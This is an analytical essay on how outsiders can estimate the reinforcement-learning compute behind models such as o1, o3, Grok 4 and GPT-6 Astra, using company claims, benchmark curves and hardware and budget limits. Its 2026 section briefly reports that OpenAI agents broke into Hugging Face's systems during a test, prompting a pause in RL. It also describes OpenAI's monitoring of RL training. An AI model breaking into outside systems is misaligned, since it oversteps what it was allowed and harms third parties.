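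The share of a model's training compute spent after pretraining is also a different quantity from the share of its developer's total compute. Epoch AI found that final training runs accounted for a minority of research and development compute at all three developers it examined, including MiniMax and Z.ai. Even if OpenAI had spent 85 percent of one model's training compute after pretraining, we could infer little from that about how it divides its processors among research, pretraining and RL overall.

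Cursor's next model could provide a fairer comparison. Cursor is training it from scratch with SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, and says it is using "10x more total compute". If that means ten times the compute of Composer 2.5, and the highest reading of the 85 percent figure is right, the total would be about 3.9e26 FLOP. This time Cursor and SpaceXAI also have to do the pretraining, but they have not said how they will divide the compute between pretraining and later training.

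## What OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic have said about their reinforcement learning

Anyone can convert Cursor's percentages into FLOP because Moonshot published Kimi's size and the number of tokens it was pretrained on. OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic train their own base models and don't publish those numbers, so their statements about RL need closer reading. A usable statement must specify the stage of training, the model used for comparison and the unit, but the best-known statements from these companies each omit at least one.

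### The o3 chart

In a livestream about o3, OpenAI showed a chart of AIME scores against training compute for several versions of o1 and o3. On the chart, the final o3 has ten times the training compute of the final o1. According to Epoch AI, the presenters said nothing to explain the compute axis.

Epoch argues that "training compute" on the chart almost certainly means RL compute, although the term would normally include pretraining. The first version of o1 shown has four orders of magnitude less compute than o3 and three less than the final o1, yet it solves about 25 percent of the AIME problems. Leading models struggled with AIME until late 2024, so a model with that little total training compute would probably do very badly on it.

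For comparison, a thousandth of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining is about 15 billion tokens. If the axis included pretraining, the first point would be a model whose pretraining OpenAI had stopped about that early, and other points would also be models with unfinished pretraining, which OpenAI would have had little reason to make. A small model would perform better with so little compute than a full-sized o1 stopped early, but Epoch thinks it would probably fail too.

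The same points look ordinary as a record of an RL run. R1-Zero solved 15.6 percent of the 2024 AIME problems at the start of RL, and a thousandth of its run is only about ten steps. A somewhat stronger starting model could well score 25 percent after equally little RL. A December 2024 comment by OpenAI's Nat McAleese also fits this interpretation. He wrote that o3 "is powered by further scaling up reinforcement learning beyond o1", and Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter reproduced the comment in *o3 oh my*.

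Epoch's argument is convincing about pretraining, but less so about the rest of post-training. Any compute used before the first point also counts at every later point. If the axis covered all post-training, OpenAI could have spent at most a thousandth of o1's final compute figure on fine-tuning before RL. This is possible, since DeepSeek began R1's post-training with only a few thousand examples. OpenAI could also have counted reward models or fine-tuning between RL stages.

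### The written claim

OpenAI made a similar claim in writing when it released o3 on 16 April 2025. It wrote in *Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini* (2025) that it had "pushed an additional order of magnitude in both training compute and inference-time reasoning" and still saw clear gains. The sentence comes under a heading about scaling RL and contains the words "this time in RL", so it fits Epoch's reading of the chart.

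The sentence doesn't include a baseline, though. The chart suggests that OpenAI meant o1, but the company could have been comparing o3 with an earlier internal run. "An order of magnitude" is also less precise than "ten times", and a company could reasonably use it for a sevenfold or a fifteenfold increase.

The increases in training compute and inference-time reasoning (the thinking a model does before it answers) might not be independent. If o3 also wrote answers ten times as long during training, the same number of rollouts would take at least ten times as much compute. OpenAI could then have increased training compute tenfold without using more problems or more attempts per problem.

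Other writers have made the claim more definite than OpenAI did. The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* reports that "OpenAI says" it trained o3 with ten times as much reasoning compute as o1, although the word "reasoning" comes from Epoch's interpretation. Besta and colleagues write that OpenAI reported another order of magnitude in "train-time RL compute". Both are probably right about what OpenAI meant, but neither is independent evidence for the claim.

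### Grok 4 and its four baselines

xAI was more explicit about the training stage and less consistent about the comparison. In xAI's *Grok 4* (2025), the announcement of 9 July, the company wrote that it had used its 200,000-GPU cluster, Colossus, for RL "at pretraining scale". The run used "over an order of magnitude more compute than had been used previously". xAI didn't specify whether "previously" referred to Grok 3, to its own earlier experiments or to the whole industry.

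Speakers at the launch presentation used other baselines. According to a rough machine transcript that Metacast published as *Elon Musk's Gives AI Updates!!!* (2025), Elon Musk claimed that training increased by an order of magnitude from Grok 2 to Grok 3 and again from Grok 3 to Grok 4, or 100 times in all. A colleague, whom R&D World identifies as Wu, then pointed out that the first increase was in pretraining compute. R&D World quotes him as saying that for Grok 4 "we're putting a lot of compute into reasoning and RL". Jimmy Ba, an xAI co-founder, claimed that Grok 4 used ten times more RL compute than any other model.

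A week later, Stephanie Palazzolo reported a fourth version in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*. She wrote that xAI said it had used ten times as much compute on RL for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. This version is the most useful of the four because it specifies both the training stage and the earlier model.

Wu's distinction shows why Musk's two tenfold increases can't simply be multiplied. The opening slide of the presentation showed Grok 3 and Grok 4 with equal pretraining. If pretraining stays the same and RL grows tenfold, total compute has to grow by less than tenfold, however much RL the earlier model had:

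| Earlier model's RL, relative to pretraining | New model's RL, relative to pretraining | Increase in total compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 1.09 times |
| 10% | 100% | 1.8 times |
| 100% | 1,000% | 5.5 times |

The middle row matches xAI's account if "pretraining scale" means as many FLOP as pretraining. Grok 4's total would then be 1.8 times Grok 3's, but *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that training Grok 4 took more than ten times the processing power used to train its predecessor. Grok 4's total would also be about 20 times Grok 2's, assuming that Grok 2 had a tenth of the pretraining and negligible RL. Musk's factor of 100 would therefore be five times too high as a statement about total compute.

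Ba's comparison with other models is the hardest to accept as a measurement, because xAI would have needed RL figures for rivals such as o3, and OpenAI hadn't published any. Taken literally, Ba's claim and the one Palazzolo reports also imply that no rival had used more RL compute than Grok 3, since Grok 4 would have had exactly ten times Grok 3's RL compute and at least ten times that of every rival. This could be true, but xAI gave no evidence for it.

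### Pretraining scale and 200,000 GPUs

The phrase "at pretraining scale" could mean that xAI's RL matched its pretraining in number of GPUs, in GPU-hours or in FLOP. At the rates the Allen Institute measured for Olmo 3 32B Think, RL that took as many GPU-hours as pretraining would use only about a twentieth as many FLOP.

The size of the cluster isn't enough to determine the run's compute either, because xAI hasn't disclosed how long the run lasted. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that Colossus opened in September 2024 with 100,000 GPUs and that, according to xAI, it passed 200,000 in May 2025. It had therefore been that large for between 40 and 70 days at the launch on 9 July. Ba spoke of using all 200,000 GPUs, but a two-month run on them would use eight or nine times as much compute as a one-week run.

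Grok 4's RL may not have used the whole cluster, even during those weeks. Musk said at the launch that Grok 4 was based on version six of xAI's foundation model, and that version seven was already training and would finish within a few weeks. If xAI was training version seven on Colossus, some of the GPUs were unavailable for Grok 4's RL.

xAI also wrote that new infrastructure and algorithms had made its training six times as compute-efficient. If most of this came from keeping the GPUs busier, ten times as many FLOP would have required only about 1.7 times as many GPU-hours. If it came from learning more per FLOP, xAI might have included the improvement in its tenfold figure, in which case the actual FLOP could also have risen by as little as 1.7 times. The wording, "training on over an order of magnitude more compute", makes this second possibility less likely, but it would be good to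 know which kind of efficiency xAI meant.

xAI's chart has no units that could resolve this. It plots Grok 4's accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions, against an axis labelled only "Compute". One part of the chart carries the label "TTC", presumably for test-time compute, which would mean that the axis mixes training with thinking during use. On stage, the speakers described increases in training compute only as multiples.

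There was also no technical report for Grok 4. According to the DeepLearning.AI article, xAI hadn't published a model card or described how it built the model. In *Grok 4 various things*, Mowshowitz still described it as having used "a ludicrous amount of post-training compute" compared with every other model. He may be right, but outsiders have to rely on xAI's own claims for that comparison.

### Amodei's dollar figures

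In January 2025, shortly after DeepSeek released R1, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that spending on RL was "small for all players". He added that "Spending $1M instead of $0.1M is enough to get huge gains", and that companies were working quickly to raise their spending to "hundreds of millions and billions".

Amodei didn't attach either of the small figures to a model. Epoch can't tell whether they are estimates for models such as o1 or R1, or hypothetical. They seem at least partly illustrative, because Amodei used similar round numbers to explain scaling laws a few paragraphs earlier in the essay. His example was a $1 million model that might solve 20 percent of important coding tasks and a $10 million model that might solve 40 percent.

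The scale was about right for DeepSeek, at least, which later reported a cost of $294,000 for R1, between Amodei's two figures. He presumably knew what Anthropic was spending, but he could only guess about OpenAI. He introduced the passage in which he says R1 and o1 "appear to be at similar scale" as his best understanding from the outside.

A dollar figure also leaves the FLOP uncertain by an order of magnitude. At $2 per GPU-hour, $1 million pays for 500,000 GPU-hours, which would give about 6e23 FLOP at V3's pretraining speed but about 6e22 at the speed of R1-Zero's RL run. Epoch equates the forecast's "hundreds of millions" with more than 1e26 FLOP, based on the cost of pretraining V3, but at R1-Zero's efficiency $300 million would give about 2e25.

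Amodei's forecast is weak evidence of what Anthropic did next, because he gave no date, named no company, and described only an intention ("working very quickly to scale up"). The closest he came to giving a figure for an Anthropic model was saying that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train. Anthropic had trained that model nine to twelve months earlier, before RL for reasoning became a focus of scaling, so the figure can't be split into pretraining and a reasoning stage.

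### Statements about RL runs in 2026

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and that its "largest planned frontier RL run remains on hold". It explained that a group of its agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July, and that it had begun to suspect that its next model, Astra, could carry out serious cyberattacks.

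Two weeks later, OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that on 28 August it had restarted "the large frontier RL run that was previously paused". This is probably the same run, though the wording leaves some doubt about whether the run had begun before the pause. OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experiments.

"Largest planned" only ranks the run among OpenAI's own plans. The next largest could have been half the size or a hundredth of it. OpenAI gave no GPU count, duration or cost, and it didn't compare the run with any pretraining run, so it's impossible to tell whether OpenAI now uses more compute for RL than for pretraining.

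Attributing this run to the GPT-6 Astra model that OpenAI released on 3 September would also be a mistake. *Path to Astra* describes the larger RL runs that OpenAI had held back as intended for "future versions of Astra". The run also restarted six days before the launch, so it is unlikely to have contributed much to the released model.

OpenAI gave a GPU count for the released model, GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained it on more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas, in the company's largest training run so far. In PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman likewise calls it "the first run that we've trained on more than 100,000 GPUs". The article also describes the hardware as 100,000 server racks, which must be a mistake, because each of those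 racks holds 72 GPUs and 100,000 racks would hold 7.2 million.

Neither account specifies how long the GPUs ran or for which stage of training, and "run" could mean pretraining alone. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" without dividing the compute between them. According to Axios, Astra is also the first OpenAI model for which other models played a significant role in supervising training. If that supervision included scoring rollouts, a formula based on Astra's own parameters would omit the compute used for scoring.

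The August post gives a figure for monitoring overhead that can be used in a calculation. OpenAI now monitors all RL training that involves tools on its most capable models, and estimates the overhead at roughly 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored, though it warns that this varies substantially between workloads. Generating rollouts is inference, and takes 2 of the usual 8 FLOP per parameter per token. If the 20 percent is in FLOP, monitoring raises the total from 8 to 8.4, an increase of 5 percent. If it is in GPU-hours and generation takes 70 percent of the time, the run needs 14 percent more GPU-hours.

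### What a ratio can establish

OpenAI's and xAI's multiples give an absolute figure only when combined with a compute estimate for the baseline model. To get o3's FLOP count by multiplying by ten, one needs o1's, and any error in the o1 estimate carries over in full. Anyone who used Epoch's original R1-Zero estimate for o1 would have carried its fiftyfold error over to o3.

Combining several claims makes the result less certain. If o3 was the rival with the most RL compute when Ba spoke, Grok 4 would have at least ten times o3's RL compute and 100 times o1's. But if each "order of magnitude" could mean anything from 5 to 20, the combined factor is between 25 and 400, and that range doesn't include the uncertainty in o1's own RL compute.

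A ratio gives some information about growth. OpenAI released o3 four months after o1, and Epoch pointed out that RL compute could not keep growing tenfold every few months. Total training compute for leading models was growing about fourfold per year. If RL compute was less than three orders of magnitude below that total, it could catch up within about a year, and could then grow only as fast as the total.

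xAI announced RL "at pretraining scale" less than three months after OpenAI released o3. If xAI meant FLOP, RL had caught up with the pretraining of at least one leading model sooner than Epoch's timetable suggested. If it meant the number of GPUs, RL could still have been well behind. The ratio alone can't distinguish between the two.

### Why companies make these claims

Relative claims let a company advertise progress without revealing its compute budget. OpenAI could tell customers and investors that more RL compute still improved results, while its competitors learned neither the starting point nor the amount. The company can also choose the comparison, since a new RL run looks much larger next to a small first attempt than next to pretraining.

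xAI had a particular reason to emphasize size. Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025) describes the company as racing OpenAI and Anthropic while trying to satisfy investors with "wild expectations". It had also just doubled its cluster, and ten times more RL than anyone else would be a good use for the new GPUs. None of this makes the claim false, but it is a reason to prefer the comparison with Grok 3, for which xAI had both numbers, over the comparison with rivals.

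Amodei's incentives were different. He was arguing for stricter American controls on exports of AI chips to China, shortly after a Chinese company had matched o1 with R1. Both his low figure for the current cost of RL and his high forecast supported his case. If RL was still cheap, R1 didn't show that chips were unimportant, and if RL was about to cost hundreds of millions of dollars, access to chips would soon matter more.

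By August 2026, OpenAI could gain from showing restraint as well as scale. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic responded to the pause by claiming that its own safeguards prevent the kind of behaviour that might require one. Calling the delayed run the "largest planned" makes OpenAI's restraint sound greater, and investors also learn that a larger run is coming. The pause does seem to have set OpenAI back, since the company wrote that securing its research systems had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Even so, "largest" is too vague to use in an estimate of RL compute.

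## Whether benchmark scores reveal reinforcement-learning compute

OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic publish benchmark scores with nearly every release. One could try to estimate a closed model's RL compute from these scores by assuming that scores rise predictably with RL compute, then using a curve of that relationship to find the approximate compute that corresponds to the model's score.

The first step is partly true. The second ignores how long the model reasoned before answering. The third requires the curve for that model, and outsiders usually have curves only for other models.

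### Ord's reading of OpenAI's charts

OpenAI launched o1 with two charts of AIME scores, one showing the score rising with RL compute and the other with inference compute. Both lines are fairly straight on a logarithmic scale. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (Ord, 2025) compares their slopes. A 100-fold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20 to 80 percent, while the same increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. At that rate, going from 20 to 80 percent would take about 10,000 times as much RL compute.

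Ord took a second measurement from the o3 chart, where increasing RL compute by four orders of magnitude raised the score from about 26 to 88 percent. He also compared finished models and found that o3 matched o1's scores with about a third of the tokens, as one would expect if a tenfold increase in RL compute improves scores as much as a threefold increase in inference compute.

GPT-5 needed about a third of o3's tokens on two other benchmarks, which he thought was consistent with another tenfold increase in RL. This evidence is weaker because he had no independent figure for GPT-5's RL compute. A better base model, or training that favoured shorter answers, could have saved as many tokens.

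Estimating relative RL compute from a score looks feasible on the straight part of o1's chart, but the chart can't give a figure in FLOP because its compute axis has relative units. The score rises by about 16.5 points for each tenfold increase in RL compute, so a five-point error in the score changes the estimate by only a factor of two. This applies only to o1 on its own chart.

Ord also estimated that matching the jump from one GPT generation to the next would take a millionfold increase in RL compute. He combined his slopes with two earlier estimates that a 100-fold increase in training compute improves performance about as much as a 1,000-fold increase in inference compute. One of those estimates comes from board games, so the millionfold figure is much less certain than the slopes. He expected a further 10- or 100-fold increase in RL compute to bring another jump or two in reasoning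 ability, after which RL compute would no longer be small relative to pretraining compute.

### Objections and replies

Ord first published his analysis as an online essay in October 2025, and readers raised several objections. One reader argued that RL raises the level at which extra inference stops helping. GPT-4 could not match GPT-5 however much inference it used. If RL and inference were interchangeable at Ord's rate, Grok 4 before RL should have matched the finished model when given 100 times as much inference.

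He agreed that RL lets a model make productive use of longer reasoning, and thought that most of RL's benefit comes from this. The developer therefore pays for RL once, but for longer answers every time someone uses the model. This reply is reasonable, but it means that the 10,000-to-100 rule compares two slopes and can't be used to swap one kind of compute for the other.

The same reader expected the next thousandfold increase in RL to help at least as much as the last, and thought customers would pay more for models that could do longer tasks. Ord doubted that consumers who now pay about $1 a day would accept anything like a thousandfold price increase. He conceded that the essay's line about perhaps having lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence was stronger than he had intended. The November version says that we "may be losing" that ability.

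A more technical objection concerned the reason for the shallow slope. Ord had connected it to how little information RL provides per FLOP. A reader pointed out that a constant disadvantage would shift the curve sideways without making it flatter. He accepted this and suggested that growing answer length could be part of the explanation. R1-Zero's answers lengthened roughly in proportion to the number of steps, so total compute grew with the square of that number:

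compute ∝ steps², so log(steps) = ½ × log(compute)

If answers lengthen in proportion to the number of training steps, a 100-fold increase in compute allows only ten times as many steps. If the score depends on the logarithm of the number of steps, its slope against compute is then half what it would be with answers of constant length. A developer could avoid this loss by controlling answer length. Two developers could therefore have curves with different slopes because they handled long answers differently, and an outsider who used one curve for both would get at least one estimate wrong.

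### ScaleRL and the saturating curve

A straight line can't continue forever, because no score exceeds 100 percent. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted a curve that levels off:

score = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here C is the RL compute, R₀ is the score at the start, and A is the ceiling, the score the run would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Together, C_mid and B describe efficiency, or how quickly the model approaches the ceiling. An efficient recipe can still have a low ceiling, so the recipe that scores highest in a small trial may not do so in a large run.

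Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 processors, mostly to train an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. They measured accuracy on 1,000 problems held out from training. They combined the best choices from their trials into a recipe called ScaleRL and ran it for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours closely predicted accuracy for the rest of the run. For Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 hours predicted accuracy up to 45,000 hours.

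This is good evidence for the first step of the argument only when the model, the recipe and the type of problem stay the same. Khatri and colleagues raised the ceiling of an earlier recipe from 52 to 61 percent by computing the model's final layer at higher precision. A model that scores 51 percent could therefore be near the end of a very long run without this fix, or partway through a much shorter run with it.

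The limit on answer length also had a large effect. In two runs that used the same base model and differed only in this limit, raising it from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens lifted the ceiling from 61 to 64.5 percent but more than quadrupled C_mid. The fitted values imply that reaching 55 percent would take about 3.5 times as many GPU-hours with the higher limit.

### Working backwards near the ceiling

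Suppose an outsider had the complete fit for the 100,000-hour run, with a ceiling of 64.5 percent, a B of 1.70 and a C_mid of 10,909 GPU-hours. The table shows the scores this fit implies for two assumed starting points. The last row extrapolates to ten times the compute of the actual run.

| RL compute in GPU-hours | Share of possible gain | Score if the start was 0% | Score if the start was 30% |
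|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 46.3% | 29.9% | 46.0% |
| 30,000 | 84.8% | 54.7% | 59.3% |
| 100,000 | 97.7% | 63.0% | 63.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.95% | 64.5% | 64.5% |

Between 10,000 and 100,000 hours, the score rises by at least 17 points, which is easy to detect. Between 100,000 and 1,000,000 hours, it rises by at most 1.4 points. After repeating a smaller run three times, Khatri and colleagues adopted an error margin of two points for the ceiling, so the gain from the second tenfold increase would be too small to distinguish from noise.

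Solving the equation for compute shows where the trouble comes from:

C = C_mid × ((score − R₀) / (A − score))^(1/B)

As the score approaches the ceiling, the denominator approaches zero, and even a small error in A causes a very large error in the compute estimate. For a score of 63 percent and a starting score of zero, with B and C_mid unchanged, a ceiling of 66.5 percent gives about 60,000 GPU-hours, 64.5 percent gives 98,000, and 63.5 percent gives 188,000. A ceiling of 62.5 percent gives no estimate because the model's score is already above it. All four ceilings are within the two-point margin.

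The choice of curve can cause even larger errors. When Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law to the same run, the fitted ceiling was 100 percent if they included data from 1,500 GPU-hours onwards and 74 percent if they started at 5,000. The actual scores levelled off near 65 percent.

### How well the curves hold up in later work

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the saturating curve against a simpler one that rises by a fixed amount with each tenfold increase in compute. They trained two versions of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, one on mathematics alone and one on mathematics and code. They fitted both curves to the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350, or nearly twice the compute. The two curves were often almost indistinguishable over the first 200 steps, so those steps alone couldn't have shown whether a model would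 level off. Afterwards, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the simpler curve, while the other levelled off.

The predictions were reliable for mathematics but much less so for coding and planning. This variation matters because outsiders want to use public benchmarks, whereas Khatri and colleagues fitted their curves to problems from the training collection. More RL doesn't guarantee a higher score outside the subject the model was trained on. When Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen and a Gemma model on the same mathematics problems, on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse.

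Shen and colleagues couldn't reliably estimate the ceiling in their chess experiments because most of their runs ended well before the scores levelled off, so they used the simpler curve instead. Together with the ScaleRL results, this means that an outsider will find the ceiling hard to estimate until the scores level off, after which the score contains little information about compute.

### Equal scores from very different budgets

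The curve also depends on the model's training before RL. At the same RL compute, the chess models that predicted moves better after pretraining scored higher. Those pretrained on more tokens also tended to gain more from each tenfold increase in RL compute. Shen and colleagues saw the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics, which they tested at 14 points between 10 billion and 200 billion pretraining tokens.

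In the ScaleRL study, Llama 4 Scout outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model with one-sixth of the RL compute. An outsider who interpreted Scout's score using the smaller model's curve would have overestimated its RL compute by a factor of at least six. Scout's fitted ceiling was 71 percent, so its highest scores would have been above the smaller model's curve, making an estimate impossible. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that reasoning scores can differ widely even among models with similar pretraining compute. Matching a closed model with an open one of similar pretraining compute therefore wouldn't solve the problem.

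Distillation can replace much of the RL, as it did for Phi-4-reasoning-plus and Llama-Nemotron Ultra, or even all of it. Cheng and colleagues trained one copy of their Qwen model only on solutions from a larger Qwen model, and it beat the RL-trained copies on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Each RL-trained copy had generated about 1.6 million answers in training and the distilled copy none, so ranking the copies' RL compute by GPQA Diamond score alone would have put them in the wrong order. The distilled copy did worse on many other tasks, so the two methods aren't interchangeable.

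A developer can also distil from a teacher model before running RL. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) classes this kind of warm start as mainly changing how efficiently a model approaches its ceiling. The model then needs less RL to reach a given score, so an outsider who doesn't know about the teacher will overestimate the RL compute. Closed developers could use models they have never released as teachers.

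Longer answers raise scores without any additional training. In an analysis of the gains from reasoning, Epoch AI found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 10 to 20 times as many tokens with extended thinking, and scored higher. The weights, and so the RL compute, were the same in both settings. By Ord's rule of thumb, using three times as many tokens raises scores as much as using ten times as much RL compute. If two models differ threefold in token use, ignoring that difference could put the estimate of RL compute off by a factor of ten.

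Models trained from the same base model with the same total RL compute can still score differently. In *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, small Qwen models reached different rewards depending on how the compute was divided between generating answers, scoring them and updating the model. The experiments were small, with few repeats, so the size of the effect in frontier models is unknown.

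### Epoch's compute-equivalent gain

Epoch AI used benchmark scores to estimate how much more pretraining GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, not how much reinforcement-learning compute o1 used. It fitted a curve of score against pretraining compute for OpenAI's GPT models, found the compute at which the curve reached o1's score, and divided that by GPT-4o's compute to get what it calls the compute-equivalent gain.

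The gain for o1 on GPQA Diamond was about 9. Estimates of this gain across three benchmarks and several pairs of models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10.

A gain of 10 means that the older method would have needed nine times GPT-4o's training compute on top of what it already had. It doesn't measure how much compute OpenAI used for RL. Epoch AI thinks the reasoning models most likely used less than 20 percent more training compute than their non-reasoning counterparts. If so, treating the gain as compute spent would overestimate the compute used for reasoning training at least 45-fold. The 20 percent is Epoch's judgement and not a disclosed figure, but a large gain from little compute is what one would expect from a better training method.

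The gain also varies by benchmark. With the largest thinking budget, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain was four times as large on a mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. For Claude, thinking longer contributed roughly as much as the reasoning training. A measure of RL compute would have to give the same value for the same model on every benchmark and at every thinking budget. The pairings of reasoning models with base models are also partly guesses, since Epoch AI doesn't know whether o3 was built on GPT-4o or the later GPT-4.1.

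### What scores can rule out

A high benchmark score alone sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on a model's RL compute. Near a benchmark's ceiling, a developer can use ten times as much RL compute and gain only a point or two. A model can also reach a high score with little RL of its own if it is distilled from a stronger model, meaning that it is trained on that model's outputs.

Scores can still help rule out very low RL compute in some cases. R1-Zero needed thousands of RL steps to reach its final AIME score without a teacher model. If another model reaches a similar score with a similar base, similar answer lengths and no teacher, it is very unlikely that its developer used almost no RL. This argument is fairly persuasive for o1, which had no stronger public model to learn from. It is weaker for later models, whose developers had more teachers available, including their own earlier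 models.

Scores can also cast doubt on a company's claim. Suppose a company reports using ten times as much RL compute on the same base model, and the older model was well below its ceiling. On AIME, Ord's slopes predict a gain of about 16 points, or the same score with a third of the tokens. If neither appeared, the company might have used an inefficient recipe or meant something else by "compute". A gain of the expected size would be consistent with the claim but wouldn't confirm it, because a better teacher could have the same effect.

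Scores from several points in a run are more useful than a single final score. If they are still climbing steadily at the end, as on OpenAI's o1 chart, the developer stopped while RL was still improving results on that benchmark, though the scores don't show how much further they could have risen.

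## Ranges for o1, o3 and Grok 4

Since scores are of little use here, two approaches remain. One is to work out the most RL compute a company could have used, given its processors, money and time. The other is to scale up from a model whose RL compute is known, usually R1. Neither gives a precise figure for o1, o3 or Grok 4, but together they rule out many values.

### What the hardware allowed

A cluster's size and running time set a limit on its arithmetic:

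ceiling in FLOP = GPUs × peak FLOP per second × utilization × seconds

xAI ran Grok 4's RL on Colossus, which had 200,000 GPUs by the time of the launch. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds. At the H100's peak of 1e15 FLOP per second and 30 percent utilization, the cluster could have performed

200,000 × 1e15 × 0.3 × 7.8 million ≈ 4.7e26 FLOP

At 10 percent utilization, the ceiling falls to 1.6e26.

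Even 10 percent utilization may be too high for RL. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of AI models, gives 30 to 50 percent as typical of large training runs, but that range is meant for pretraining-style runs. For RL, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 5 to 20 percent in the main text but 1 to 10 percent in a simulation described in the appendix. R1-Zero's 3.5 percent would be below the first range and near the middle of the second. At 1 to 20 percent utilization, the 90-day ceiling for Colossus is 1.6e25 to 3.1e26 FLOP.

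Ninety days is also a high estimate, since Colossus had been at its full size for only 40 to 70 days when xAI launched Grok 4. At 10 percent utilization, 40 to 70 days gives 7e25 to 1.2e26 FLOP, plus whatever compute xAI had already used on a smaller cluster.

Outsiders know the size of OpenAI's whole fleet better than the size of any cluster it used for RL. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had computing power equivalent to 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 and 386,000 at the end of 2024. If the fleet grew by a constant percentage each month, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 200,000 H100s in the middle of 2024, when it was probably training o1.

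OpenAI couldn't have put all of that into one run. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch's Josh You estimates that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. This count is higher than Epoch's 386,000 H100-equivalents, probably because it includes older chips. He thinks tying up around half of the GPUs for three months "would be pretty irresponsible", because OpenAI also needed them to serve customers and run experiments. Using half the fleet for 90 days at 10 percent utilization gives a ceiling of about 8e25 FLOP for o1 and 1.5e26 for o3.

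These ceilings are thousands of times higher than the estimate for R1-Zero. They show that OpenAI had the hardware for a far larger RL run than DeepSeek's, but not that it carried one out.

### What the money allowed

Spending should give a tighter limit, because a developer's research budget has to pay for much more than the final run of each model. Denain and Wu compared the two for three companies:

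| Company | Research and development compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, Q4 2024 to Q3 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, H2 2024 to H1 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, models the companies never released, and other research. These are shares of spending in dollars. Denain and Wu expect GPU utilization to be lower in research than in final runs, so the final runs' share of the FLOP is probably higher than their share of spending.

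For OpenAI, 9.6 percent is about $480 million. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would buy 240 million hours, or 8.6e25 FLOP at 10 percent utilization. No single RL run could have used all of it, because the $480 million also covers GPT-4.5, GPT-4o, the video model Sora Turbo and several others. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. The middle of those ranges comes to about $390 million, which would leave roughly $90 million for everything else, or 1.6e25 FLOP at 10 percent utilization.

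The 9.6 percent already includes a guess about the compute used for reasoning training, so using it as a ceiling for o1 and o3 would be partly circular. Only the $5 billion comes from reports of OpenAI's finances, and even that includes a guess about how the company spreads research costs over several years. Epoch estimated the cost of the final runs itself. For the o-series, which includes o1 and a preview of o3 from December 2024, it assumed that RL and other reasoning training took between 1 and 30 percent of the base model's compute.

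That guess is still the closest thing to a published range for o1 and o3. Epoch presumes that the larger o-series models were built on GPT-4o, which it estimates at 1e25 to 5e25 FLOP. Taking 1 percent of the lower figure and 30 percent of the higher gives a range of 1e23 to 1.5e25 FLOP. The 1 percent figure matches past practice, since most language models before o1 used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

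MiniMax's spending provides a rough check that doesn't depend on this assumption. Its RL run for M1 cost $534,700, or about 0.4 percent of the research compute spending in the table. If OpenAI had spent the same share of its $5 billion on o1's RL, the run would have cost $19 million and used 1e24 FLOP at 3.5 percent utilization or 3e24 FLOP at 10 percent. There is no particular reason to expect equal shares, but the calculation shows that a run a hundred times the size of R1-Zero's would have been a small part of OpenAI's budget.

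### Serial time

A developer with unlimited GPUs would still need time to generate the rollouts. In a synchronous system, where each round lasts at least as long as its longest rollout, the shortest possible duration is

time ≥ rounds of generation × longest rollout / generation speed

At 50 tokens per second, a rollout of 32,768 tokens takes about 11 minutes, so about 12,000 rounds fit in 90 days. If the longest rollouts are 100,000 tokens, only 3,900 rounds fit. Agents that wait for tests or web pages would complete even fewer.

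The formula uses the number of rounds, which can be much smaller than the number of training steps, as it was in R1-Zero's run. Epoch's estimate of seven to eight days for that run was close to the actual duration only because two large errors offset each other. Epoch treated every step as a round and used the mean length instead of the longest.

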